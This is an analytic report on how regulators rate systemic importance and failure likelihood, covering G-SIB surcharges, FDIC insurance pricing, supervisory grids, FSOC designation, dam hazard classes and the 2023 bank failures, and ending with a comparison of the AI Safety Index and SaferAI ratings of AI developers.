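The proposal would also make four other changes to the calculation:

- It would divide the fixed multipliers for the other four categories by 1.2. Method 2 turns dollar amounts directly into points, so scores rise as the economy grows. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 score of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% while their combined method 1 score fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap largely to economic growth and inflation rather than to greater systemic risk. A bank with total exposures of $2,000 billion gets 88 points for size at present and would get 74.
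- After that, the multipliers would fall each year in line with average growth in US GDP. They would not rise in a slump, because that would raise capital requirements at a bad time.
- Funding would make up about 20% of the eight banks' combined score, as the Federal Reserve intended in 2015. It has made up about 30%, partly because the data were poor when the Federal Reserve set the figure of 350.
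- Banks would report several measures as averages over the year. At present many count only on 31 December, and studies have found that some banks trim their derivatives and other positions just before that date.

According to Banking Dive, the surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, which would shrink the jumps between buckets.

On their own, the lower multipliers and the smaller share for funding would cut the eight banks' combined method 2 score by about a quarter, but averaging and new definitions would change that figure. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal and the wider capital package. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* quotes him calling the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". The advocacy group Better Markets supports parts of the surcharge proposal but alleges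 eight legal and procedural deficiencies. The proposal was not final at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress at that time that she expected to finish it shortly.

### Deposit insurance: one number from two scores

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges American banks to insure their deposits. If a bank fails, the FDIC's fund pays, so like any insurer, the FDIC has reason to consider both the chance of a claim and its size. Since April 2011, it has used two scores to price insurance for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

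The performance score is about likelihood. Examiners' confidential ratings of the bank make up 30% of it, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding 20%. The loss severity score estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed, relative to the bank's domestic deposits. The FDIC turns the severity score into a multiplier:

multiplier = 0.8 + 0.005 × (loss severity score − 5)

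The multiplier can't go below 0.8 or above 1.2. The total score is the performance score times the multiplier, and it can't go below 30 or above 90. The FDIC can also move the total by up to 15 points if it thinks the formula has missed something. It then calculates the price, as a yearly rate on roughly the bank's assets minus its equity:

rate = lowest rate + [1.4245 × (total score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385] × (highest rate − lowest rate)

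From January 2023, rates ranged from 5 to 32 basis points before some further adjustments. The next table shows the result for four invented banks.

| | Loss severity score 5 | Loss severity score 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score 40 | 5.2 basis points | 8.2 basis points |
| Performance score 80 | 14.0 basis points | 32.0 basis points |

If each bank pays on $100 billion, the safest pays about $52 million a year and the riskiest $320 million.

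The FDIC's formula resembles PD times LGD, but it mostly charges for likelihood and adjusts for severity. The performance score can triple the total score. Severity can raise the total by at most half, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the performance score, however much worse the loss would be. The formula also measures a much narrower loss than systemic impact, because it counts losses to the insurance fund but not to other banks or the wider economy.

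The FDIC wanted to charge banks when they took on risk rather than after the losses appeared. Because banks look safer in good times, it chose scorecard measures meant to show in those times how a bank would fare in bad ones. Whether the measures do this has to be tested against data, but the scorecard, which the FDIC still uses, shows that a regulator can put likelihood into a binding formula. Outsiders can't recalculate a bank's insurance rate, as they can a Basel score, because they don't know how examiners rated the bank.

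### Australia and Ireland: deciding where to send supervisors

A supervisor dividing a limited staff among hundreds of firms needs a rough idea of how likely each firm is to fail and how much damage its failure would do, but doesn't need to turn the two into a price. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, introduced its Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS) in 2002. The large insurer HIH had collapsed the year before, and critics said APRA had been too slow to act.

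Under PAIRS, supervisors judged the risks in a firm's business, the quality of its management and controls, and its capital. These judgments led to one of five probability ratings, from low to extreme. A separate four-level impact rating depended mainly on the size of the firm's Australian assets. APRA used the two ratings to decide how much attention to give a firm and, through a companion system called SOARS, what stance to take towards it. The four stances were normal supervision, closer oversight, mandated improvement and restructuring. For some probability ratings, a firm with a higher impact rating faced a tougher stance.

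A simplified grid with invented entries shows the principle.

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure unlikely | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Failure possible | Routine | Closer watch | Ordered to improve |
| Failure likely | Closer watch | Ordered to improve | Ordered to restructure |

Supervisors need less precise evidence for a grid than for a formula, because they only have to judge whether a failure is unlikely, possible or likely, not whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.3%. But they still have to choose what goes in each cell, and those choices determine how a small, badly run firm ranks against a large, well-run one. This grid gives the small firm more attention, though another regulator could reasonably do the opposite.

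In 2020 APRA replaced both systems with the Supervision Risk and Intensity Model. An independent review in 2019 had criticised its work on governance and culture, and APRA wanted to cover a broader range of risks, including these and cyber-attacks. The new model still keeps impact and likelihood separate. APRA places each firm in a tier according to the harm its failure or disruption could do. It then assesses the firm's risks separately, which helps it decide how intensively to supervise the firm.

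Nine years earlier, in 2011, Ireland's central bank had introduced PRISM (Probability Risk and Impact System) after a banking crisis forced the country to accept an international bailout. Supervisors first put each firm into one of several impact categories, which set their minimum contact with it, such as how often they met its directors and reviewed its finances. They then rated the likelihood of trouble under headings such as credit, liquidity and governance. If they found too much risk, they told the firm what to fix and by when.

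The central bank acknowledged that it didn't have enough staff to supervise every firm closely. It checked low-impact firms mainly when something had gone wrong or as part of a review of a whole group of firms, so it accepted that some small firms would fail with little warning. Deciding on impact first saves effort, but it makes estimates of likelihood weakest for low-impact firms. Supervisors rarely visit these firms, so they have little evidence for a probability rating and could miss recklessness.

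The central bank replaced PRISM with a new supervisory framework in January 2025. Under PRISM, supervision of a firm's financial soundness had been largely separate from supervision of how it treated customers. The central bank wanted one team to look at both, along with financial crime and threats to the wider system. As in Australia, the change had little to do with objections to rating impact and likelihood separately.

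### Does a regulator have to ask how likely failure is?

The 2008 crisis also involved large financial companies that weren't banks, such as the insurer AIG. Congress therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can designate a nonbank company, which places it under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules. The law allows this if serious financial trouble at the company, or its ordinary business, could endanger the financial system (FSOC, 2023).

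FSOC can read the test in two ways. It can assume that the company is in distress and ask what would follow, as the Basel Committee does, or it can first ask how likely distress is.

In 2012 FSOC issued guidance that sorted its evidence into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) concerned the damage that a company's distress would do. FSOC said the other three (leverage, the risk of running short of cash, and existing regulation) concerned a company's vulnerability to distress. But when it designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, it assumed distress and looked only at the consequences, and MetLife sued.

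Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled MetLife's designation in March 2016. She found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting or explaining it. She also found that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife, and that it had assumed large losses to other firms without adequately estimating them. Her ruling on likelihood was based on what FSOC had promised in its guidance, so FSOC could still change the guidance if it did so openly and gave reasons. No appeal court settled the matter, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

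In 2019, FSOC changed its guidance so that it would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and it would consider the company's likelihood of distress when comparing them (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). It would also first try to address a risk by regulating the activity that caused it at every company engaged in that activity. In 2023, FSOC dropped both the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likelihood.

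In March 2026 FSOC proposed bringing both back, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) explains that designation would remain as a backstop for threats that rules on an activity did not address. FindKnowDo's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations* says FSOC assesses likelihood to find out whether the benefits of designating a company are speculative or substantial.

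For example, suppose a company's failure would cost others $300 billion, and designation would cost $100 million a year and halve the company's yearly chance of failing. If that chance is 0.2%, halving it saves others an average of $300 million a year, so designation is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.05%, halving it saves only $75 million a year, so FSOC should not designate the company.

The example also shows why the test is hard to apply. FSOC would have to distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 0.05% chance, and decades without a failure would be consistent with either. FSOC also needs to act well before a company is in trouble, when the estimate will probably be low. AIG still had double-A credit ratings days before the government rescued it in September 2008.

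Leaving out likelihood also has a drawback, because any company whose failure would be disastrous enough could face expensive regulation even if it was almost certain not to fail. It could escape only by becoming less important. FSOC released General Electric's finance arm in 2016 after it sold much of its business. That is a success if the aim is to have fewer companies whose failure would cause a crisis. But a company that can't shrink, or whose customers benefit from its size, might reasonably complain that regulators don't take its safety into account.

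FSOC was still working on the proposal in mid-July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a report on the September meeting, mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2026) audited FSOC's designation process and declined to judge the 2023 guidance because a revision was pending, but raised a concern that FSOC's committee on designations had not been meeting.

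In the same month, FSOC proposed to add likelihood to its decisions about nonbanks, while the Federal Reserve proposed to make the funding measure for banks a purer measure of damage. The proposals differ partly because the decisions have different effects. A bank on the G-SIB list already has a supervisor and capital rules that address its riskiness, and the surcharge adds to those requirements. For many nonbanks, designation determines whether they face this kind of federal supervision at all.

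### Dams: danger and condition in separate columns

The register of American dams keeps consequences apart from likelihood more plainly than any of the financial systems. Federal guidelines sort dams by hazard potential, which depends only on what would happen if a dam failed or its operators made a serious mistake:

- High: people would probably die.
- Significant: probably no deaths, but economic or environmental damage, or the loss of vital services.
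- Low: probably no deaths and little damage, mostly to the owner's property.

The guidelines explicitly exclude the dam's condition from the class. A crumbling dam in empty country may therefore have lower hazard potential than a new, perfectly built one above a town. If someone builds houses in the valley below, a low-hazard dam can become a high-hazard one without any change to the dam.

Inspectors record the dam's condition separately, as satisfactory, fair, poor or unsatisfactory. The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams covers more than 90,000 dams and has a column for each rating. Condition is only a rough guide to the likelihood of failure, since a sound dam can still fail in an extreme flood, but inspectors can observe it directly.

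State regulators commonly use hazard potential to decide how often to inspect a dam, how large a flood it must withstand and whether its owner needs an emergency plan. These requirements apply even to a dam in excellent repair, because they help keep it that way. Decisions about repair money also take the dam's condition into account. A federal grant programme pays only for dams that have high hazard potential and fail to meet state safety standards.

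Rating hazard separately from condition can mislead people. "High hazard" sounds like a warning that a dam is about to burst, so officials often have to explain that it describes only the damage a failure would cause. A published list of systemically important institutions can be misread in the same way. One argument for publishing the condition rating next to the hazard class is that it makes this mistake less likely.

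### Four designs

These cases suggest four ways to treat damage and likelihood.

Some regulators rank institutions by **impact alone**, meaning the damage they could do, and leave likelihood to other rules. The Basel score, dam hazard classes and FSOC's approach after 2023 all work this way. Method 2 is meant to as well, although its funding measure partly reflects likelihood of failure.

Some regulators combine impact and probability into a single score or sum. The FDIC's deposit insurance pricing is the clearest example. FSOC's cost-benefit test uses the same logic, since the expected benefit of designation depends on both.

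With a **two-way grid**, the regulator rates impact and likelihood separately and looks up the response in a table, as APRA did with PAIRS. The dam inventory records the same two kinds of rating, but each user decides how to combine them.

One approach assigns an institution to a tier according to the damage it could do if it failed. The tier sets its minimum duties or supervision, and the riskiness of its conduct determines how much more it faces within that tier. PRISM worked this way, and APRA's current model comes close.

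The designs' results differ most for large, careful institutions and small, careless ones. The table applies each design to four invented banks, using the simplified grid above for the third.

| | Bank H: large, careful | Bank J: large, careless | Bank K: small, careful | Bank L: small, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if it fails | $400 billion | $400 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
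| Yearly chance of failure | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Impact alone | Joint first | Joint first | Joint third | Joint third |
| Combined number (expected impact) | Third, $0.4 billion | First, $2 billion | Fourth, $0.04 billion | Second, $0.8 billion |
| Two-way grid | Routine | Ordered to restructure | Routine | Closer watch |
| Tier, then intensity | Full duties, routine checks | Full duties, intensive checks | Basic duties, routine checks | Basic duties, intensive checks |

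Bank L ranks above Bank H by expected impact, although Bank H's failure would do ten times the damage. That ranking may be right for setting an insurance premium, but it is riskier for deciding who has to follow the strictest rules, because Bank H's place depends on an estimated 0.1% probability of failure that nobody can check well. If the true figure is 1%, Bank H should have come first. With tiers, Bank H would get too few inspections because of the same mistake, but it would still have to meet every requirement for a large bank.

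## How well has ranking banks by impact worked?

In the spring of 2023, Credit Suisse and three large American banks failed within eight weeks. Only Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), but Swiss and American officials both took emergency measures to contain the damage. These failures are the main evidence on how well the Basel score measures the damage a bank's failure would cause. A decade of data shows how banks have responded to the capital surcharge.

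### Credit Suisse

The Financial Stability Board's *2022 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* put Credit Suisse in the lowest bucket, with a capital surcharge of 1%, four months before it failed. At the end of 2018, the bank's G-SIB score was 196, compared with 437 for JPMorgan Chase, according to Jiron and colleagues.

The Financial Stability Board's official review, *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), describes two runs on Credit Suisse. In October 2022, amid rumours on social media that the bank was insolvent, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank had about 230 billion francs in cash and assets it could sell easily, and it survived without help from the central bank. The second run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. That evening the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four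 days later FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, judged that the bank was no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

UBS, the other large Swiss bank, agreed to take it over that day, with a good deal of official help:

- The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion.
- The central bank offered two new credit lines of up to 100 billion francs each.
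- FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds. Its shareholders still received 3 billion francs in UBS shares.
- An emergency decree took away both banks' shareholders' right to vote on the merger.

Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August.

None of this shows that the ranking was wrong. The Basel Committee designed the score to measure the damage a bank's failure would cause, so a failure in the lowest bucket is no more surprising than one in the highest. Being on the list also gave the authorities an alternative to the merger. Credit Suisse had issued bonds that FINMA could convert into shares, and foreign regulators had helped to prepare the conversion. If FINMA had converted them, the bank would have reopened with common equity of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. The Swiss authorities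 chose the merger because they thought it more likely to restore confidence.

The Financial Stability Board, reviewing its own framework, concludes that it is sound. But the authorities turned down the plan the first time they could have used it on a bank this large, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

Credit Suisse failed while its capital was above the required level, but the Federal Reserve's formula for the capital surcharge assumes that a bank fails only when it runs short of capital. This assumption is a weakness in the surcharge rather than in the ranking.

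The Financial Stability Board's *2023 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2023) uses figures from the end of 2022, by which time Credit Suisse's score had dropped below the cutoff of 130. A bank's score can drop just as the bank becomes more likely to fail, because clients who leave a troubled bank make it smaller. Less than three months after the date of those figures, the Swiss government considered Credit Suisse's collapse dangerous enough to justify emergency law, so either the government overestimated the damage or the score was too low.

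### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had total assets of $209 billion (about €196 billion) at the end of 2022. On the same date, the sample of banks that the Basel Committee scores had total exposures of €102,639 billion, according to the Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Silicon Valley Bank's size was about 19 basis points of that total. With the same share on every other measure, it would have scored 19, far below the cutoff. The Committee did not score it, because it was not in the sample.

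On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. Signature Bank in New York, which had $110 billion in assets, closed two days later.

By law, the FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave depositors with losses above the insured amount. It may do otherwise only under the systemic risk exception, which requires two-thirds majorities on the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. On 12 March the three agencies used the exception to protect every depositor at both banks in full. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against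 the face value of their bonds, even if the bonds had fallen in price.

The FDIC first estimated that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors would cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for Silicon Valley Bank. By March 2024 it had raised the estimate to $19.2 billion. Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025) puts the cost at $16.7 billion as of September 2025. Other banks are covering the cost through a special charge.

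Unlike Credit Suisse's failure, Silicon Valley Bank's is evidence against the score as a measure of damage. The bank was far below the cutoff, but officials found that it could do too much damage to be allowed to fail in the ordinary way.

Defenders of the score reply that it measures *global* importance, and that national regulators can keep their own lists of banks that matter at home, although the United States has no separate list. They also argue that the exception shows only what officials feared. Officials decided over a weekend, and nobody knows what would have happened if uninsured depositors had taken losses.

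Events abroad weaken the first reply. Credit Suisse had been recovering slowly until the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, so the collapse of a bank with a score of perhaps 19 helped to bring down a G-SIB. The Bank of England had planned to put Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary into insolvency if it failed, because the subsidiary had only £11.6 billion in assets and no critical role in the financial system. On Friday 10 March it announced that it would do so. By Monday it had changed its mind and sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, partly because so many British technology firms borrowed from the bank and kept their money there.

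### Why small banks can be systemic together

The Financial Stability Board says American officials used the exception more because other banks had similar business or funding models than because of the failed banks' size. Interest rates had risen quickly, which lowered the price of existing bonds. Banks that held many of these bonds and relied on large uninsured deposits were vulnerable at the same time.

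Suppose ten banks each have $200 billion in assets and a 1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is about one in 40 million. If they hold the same bonds and attract the same kind of depositor, so that anything that causes one to fail causes all of them to fail, there is a 1% chance that a country loses all ten, with $2 trillion in assets. Each bank's Basel score is the same in both cases, because it measures that bank's share separately. A single bank with the assets and business of all ten would score about 183 and would be a G-SIB.

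Similar banks can also fail one after another. When Silicon Valley Bank closed, customers of other regional banks learned that a bank like theirs could collapse within two days, and some moved their money. The damage depends on how close the other banks already are to failing. If interest rates had been stable that year, the same failure might have affected few people outside California.

This makes it harder to separate impact from probability. The impact of one bank's failure depends partly on how likely other banks are to fail, and that likelihood changes with the economy and with what governments have already done. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, had about $230 billion in assets, twice as much as Signature. When it failed on 1 May, officials did not use the exception. By then the new lending programme was in place, and JPMorgan Chase was ready to take all the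 deposits, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $13 billion.

One response is to extend some of the G-SIBs' duties to smaller banks. According to the Financial Stability Board (2024), the European Union, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom can require any bank whose failure could be systemic to have extra resources for absorbing losses, while Canada, Mexico and Switzerland require this of banks on their domestic lists. None of the three American banks had to issue long-term debt to absorb losses. Such debt takes losses before uninsured depositors do, so it might have given those depositors less reason to run.

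### Do market prices agree with the score?

Economists have built measures of systemic importance from share prices, which offer a check on the score. One is CoVaR, which Jiron and colleagues used to estimate damage. Their version in dollars is:

dollar CoVaR = market value of the bank × β × (its return on a very bad day − its return on a median day)

A very bad day is one at the edge of the bank's worst 2.15% of days over three years. β measures how strongly falls in the market go with falls in the bank's shares. Banks with higher scores also had higher dollar CoVaR, and a score 100 points higher went with a dollar CoVaR about 50% higher. There was no clear jump at the score where G-SIB status would begin, so the cutoff does not seem to mark a natural boundary between important and unimportant banks.

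This mildly supports the score. Some of the agreement comes from bank size, because larger banks tend to have both higher market values and higher scores.

The formula also includes the bank's own riskiness. Take two banks worth $100 billion each, both with a β of 0.2 and a median return of zero. If one loses 4% of its value on a very bad day and the other loses 8%, their dollar CoVaRs are $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion, although they are equally large and equally tied to the market.

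Another measure, SRISK, mixes impact and likelihood more thoroughly. It estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a future financial crisis. The table compares two invented banks. It uses a common version of SRISK, in which a bank needs equity worth 8% of its assets, and assumes that both banks' shares would lose half their value.

| | Bank M | Bank N |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | $850 billion | $900 billion |
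| Market value of equity | $150 billion | $100 billion |
| Equity after the fall in share prices | $75 billion | $50 billion |
| Equity needed | $74 billion | $76 billion |
| SRISK | None | $26 billion |

Both banks start with $1,000 billion in assets, but only the thinly capitalised one has a shortfall. SRISK is therefore closer to expected impact than to impact. If SRISK and the Basel score rank a bank differently, the reason may just be that the bank is weak for its size. Market measures are also flawed as measures of damage, because a bank's market value collapses as it gets into trouble. This lowers its dollar CoVaR unless its shares become volatile enough to offset the fall.

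### Did G-SIBs become smaller or safer?

*Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) reports in its literature review that several studies found G-SIBs became safer. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2019) found that G-SIBs' probability of distress had fallen since the surcharge was introduced. Behn and Schramm (2021) found that banks took less risk after they were listed as G-SIBs.

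The surcharge may not be the only cause of the improvement, because G-SIBs also face closer supervision and other requirements. Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang found that G-SIBs cut their lending to companies after joining the list, but argued that stricter supervision was the main cause.

There is less evidence that the largest banks shrank. In one study, banks expanded their balance sheets more slowly after joining the list. In another, less profitable banks contracted when their surcharges rose, while profitable ones kept becoming more systemically important. S&P Global (2022) reported that nine of the 14 G-SIBs whose scores fell between 2014 and 2021 were based in Europe, including Credit Suisse. A score can therefore fall because a bank is in decline.

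Migueis and Peirce, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether the surcharge itself restrains banks. If it does, a bank just below the next bucket should grow more slowly than one in the middle, because a little growth would require it to hold a lot more capital. They used 276 yearly observations of 40 banks from 2013 to 2021. A bank in the lowest bucket counted as just below the next one if its score was about 219 to 229.

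When the test adjusted for lasting differences between banks, banks in this position increased their holdings of securities for trading or sale by 18.7 percentage points less than other banks did. Without that adjustment, the gap was only 5.2 points and could easily have been chance. Claims on other financial firms showed a clear effect only without the adjustment. Of the 24 tests of this kind, covering 12 measures in two versions each, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The effect on the overall score was close to zero, and there was almost no evidence of any effect on SRISK.

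Only about 36 of the test's observations came from banks just below a threshold. The test also would not detect any restraint that affected every G-SIB equally, wherever it stood in its bucket.

The sample totals suggest that any general restraint was weak. Total exposures rose by 48.5% between 2013 and 2021, and most of the measures grew faster than inflation and the world economy combined. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives fell by 9.7% over that period, but by the end of 2024 it was about 12% above its 2013 level, according to the Basel Committee's figures.

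### Trimming the figures in December

Banks do respond to the score in another way, which economists call window dressing. Three studies that Migueis and Peirce summarise found that G-SIBs cut back activities near the end of the year, when most banks take the figures for their scores. Behn and colleagues found cuts in a range of activities. Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik found them mainly in derivatives and dealings with other financial firms, and Berry, Khan and Rezende found that American G-SIBs reduced their over-the-counter derivatives in the last quarter.

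A bank just above a threshold can substantially reduce the capital it needs by lowering its score slightly. Suppose a bank has a score of 232 basis points and 2.32% of the derivatives market. To get down to 229, it would have to cut its derivatives by about €3,200 billion, nearly a fifth of its total. That figure is the face value of the contracts, which is far more than anyone stands to lose on them, and banks can cancel contracts that offset each other without changing their business much. The bank's surcharge would drop from 1.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets were €800 billion, it would need €4 billion less capital.

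These findings fit with the weak results from the test of growth near thresholds. That test compared one year's figures with the next year's, so a bank that trimmed its derivatives every December would show no unusual change.

Banks can still game the simple indicators that the Basel Committee prefers to models of default, by cutting their positions at year-end, when the indicators are measured. A bank that does this can be just as damaging if it fails in March, the month when both Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, as its October figures would have shown. Averaging the indicators over the year, as the Federal Reserve proposed in 2026, would make this more expensive because a bank would have to keep its positions low for longer. Outsiders can at least detect this gaming by comparing a bank's figures across quarters. They would find it harder to show that a bank had underestimated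 its own chance of failure.

### One failure in 400 bank-years

About 30 banks a year have been on the G-SIB list since 2012, or roughly 400 bank-years, and only Credit Suisse has failed. If every G-SIB had the same chance of failing and failures were independent, this record would be consistent with a yearly chance of failure anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 1.4%. That range is too wide to show whether the surcharges have reduced the probability of failure to the level regulators wanted.

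The order of the list is even harder to test. Banks with several different scores would have to fail, and the authorities would have to let the damage happen, which they have good reason not to do. The Swiss rescue prevented most of the damage that Credit Suisse's collapse would have done, and no bank from the upper buckets has failed. The sums that governments commit are a poor measure of damage, since they depend on how cautious officials are and much of the money is recovered. The three American failures provide evidence only about banks below the cutoff, where the score missed a danger that several banks shared. Whether JPMorgan Chase's failure would do more than twice as much damage as the failure of a bank at the bottom of the list remains a matter of judgment.

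## What do safety ratings of AI developers measure?

Several groups publish grades for how carefully AI developers manage risk, but these grades do not measure how much damage each company could do. The AI Safety Index covers a company's conduct broadly, and SaferAI's ratings cover its written safety policy in more detail. The public information about banks is nearly the opposite. The Basel Committee publishes figures on how much damage a bank's failure would do, while American examiners keep their ratings of how well a bank is run confidential.

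### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth in the series, rates nine companies. It came out in July 2026, and in early December the institute listed no newer edition.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a company's models before release. Most of the evidence was public, including safety frameworks, technical reports, benchmark results and news stories. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

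The indicators fall into six domains. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The experts did not have to follow fixed weights within a domain, so one could base a grade for risk assessment mainly on outside testing and another on the company's own tests.

The institute then converts the letter grades to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, and so on down to 0 for F). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. For example, if four reviewers give a company B, C+, C+ and C- for governance, its governance score is the average of 3.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 1.7, or about 2.33. The domains have between four indicators (safety frameworks) and ten (information sharing), but each counts for a sixth of the overall score.

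| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
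| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It is the industry's weakest domain.

Outsiders can recompute the scores only roughly, because the institute publishes letters for the domains and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. For Anthropic the letters give

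(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

which is a little below the published 2.66. The institute apparently rounds letters down, so that a C+ covers everything from 2.3 up to 2.7. The same calculation gives too low a figure for all nine companies, as one would expect if that is the reason. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+. The scorecard accordingly gives it a C, although the text of the results calls it a C+.

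Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a single step, such as from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the entire gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. One reviewer changing a grade could not account for Meta's 0.44 lead over Z.ai.

Governance and information sharing account for nearly 60% of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in letter grades. The two companies have the same letter grades for risk assessment and existential safety, so a reader who cares mainly about how well they test their models would see less difference between them than the overall scores show.

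Anthropic's score has barely changed in a year. It was 2.64 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.67 that winter. OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 over the same months, then fell to 2.28. These comparisons are rough because the 2026 edition has two new indicators and one new reviewer. Risk can also grow while a company's score stays steady, if its models become more dangerous and its precautions stay the same.

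### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

SaferAI rates only what companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four dimensions of equal weight:

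- Risk identification: how the company looks for known and unknown dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who checks them and what outsiders get to know.

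One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept from each kind of danger. A company could express this as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyber-attacks. The researchers give a framework 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it could hardly meet better, with five steps in between. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). Within each dimension, the researchers give more weight to the criteria they think are more important.

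Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can find exactly where. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
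| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
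| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to missing science. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is 0%.

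On risk analysis, even the best existing provisions combined would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set pairs of thresholds in advance, one for what a model can do without safeguards and one for how well the safeguards work. For example, if a model can carry out a certain share of the steps in a cyber-attack, the company's safeguards must block a certain share of attempts to misuse it. They also think a company should state the risk it accepts as both a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published probability or severity scores for its threat scenarios. Those scores would be needed to calculate a developer's expected impact.

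The paper's results are somewhat out of date because it rated Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also keeps its ratings on a website, and the Future of Life Institute says they were last updated in July 2026.

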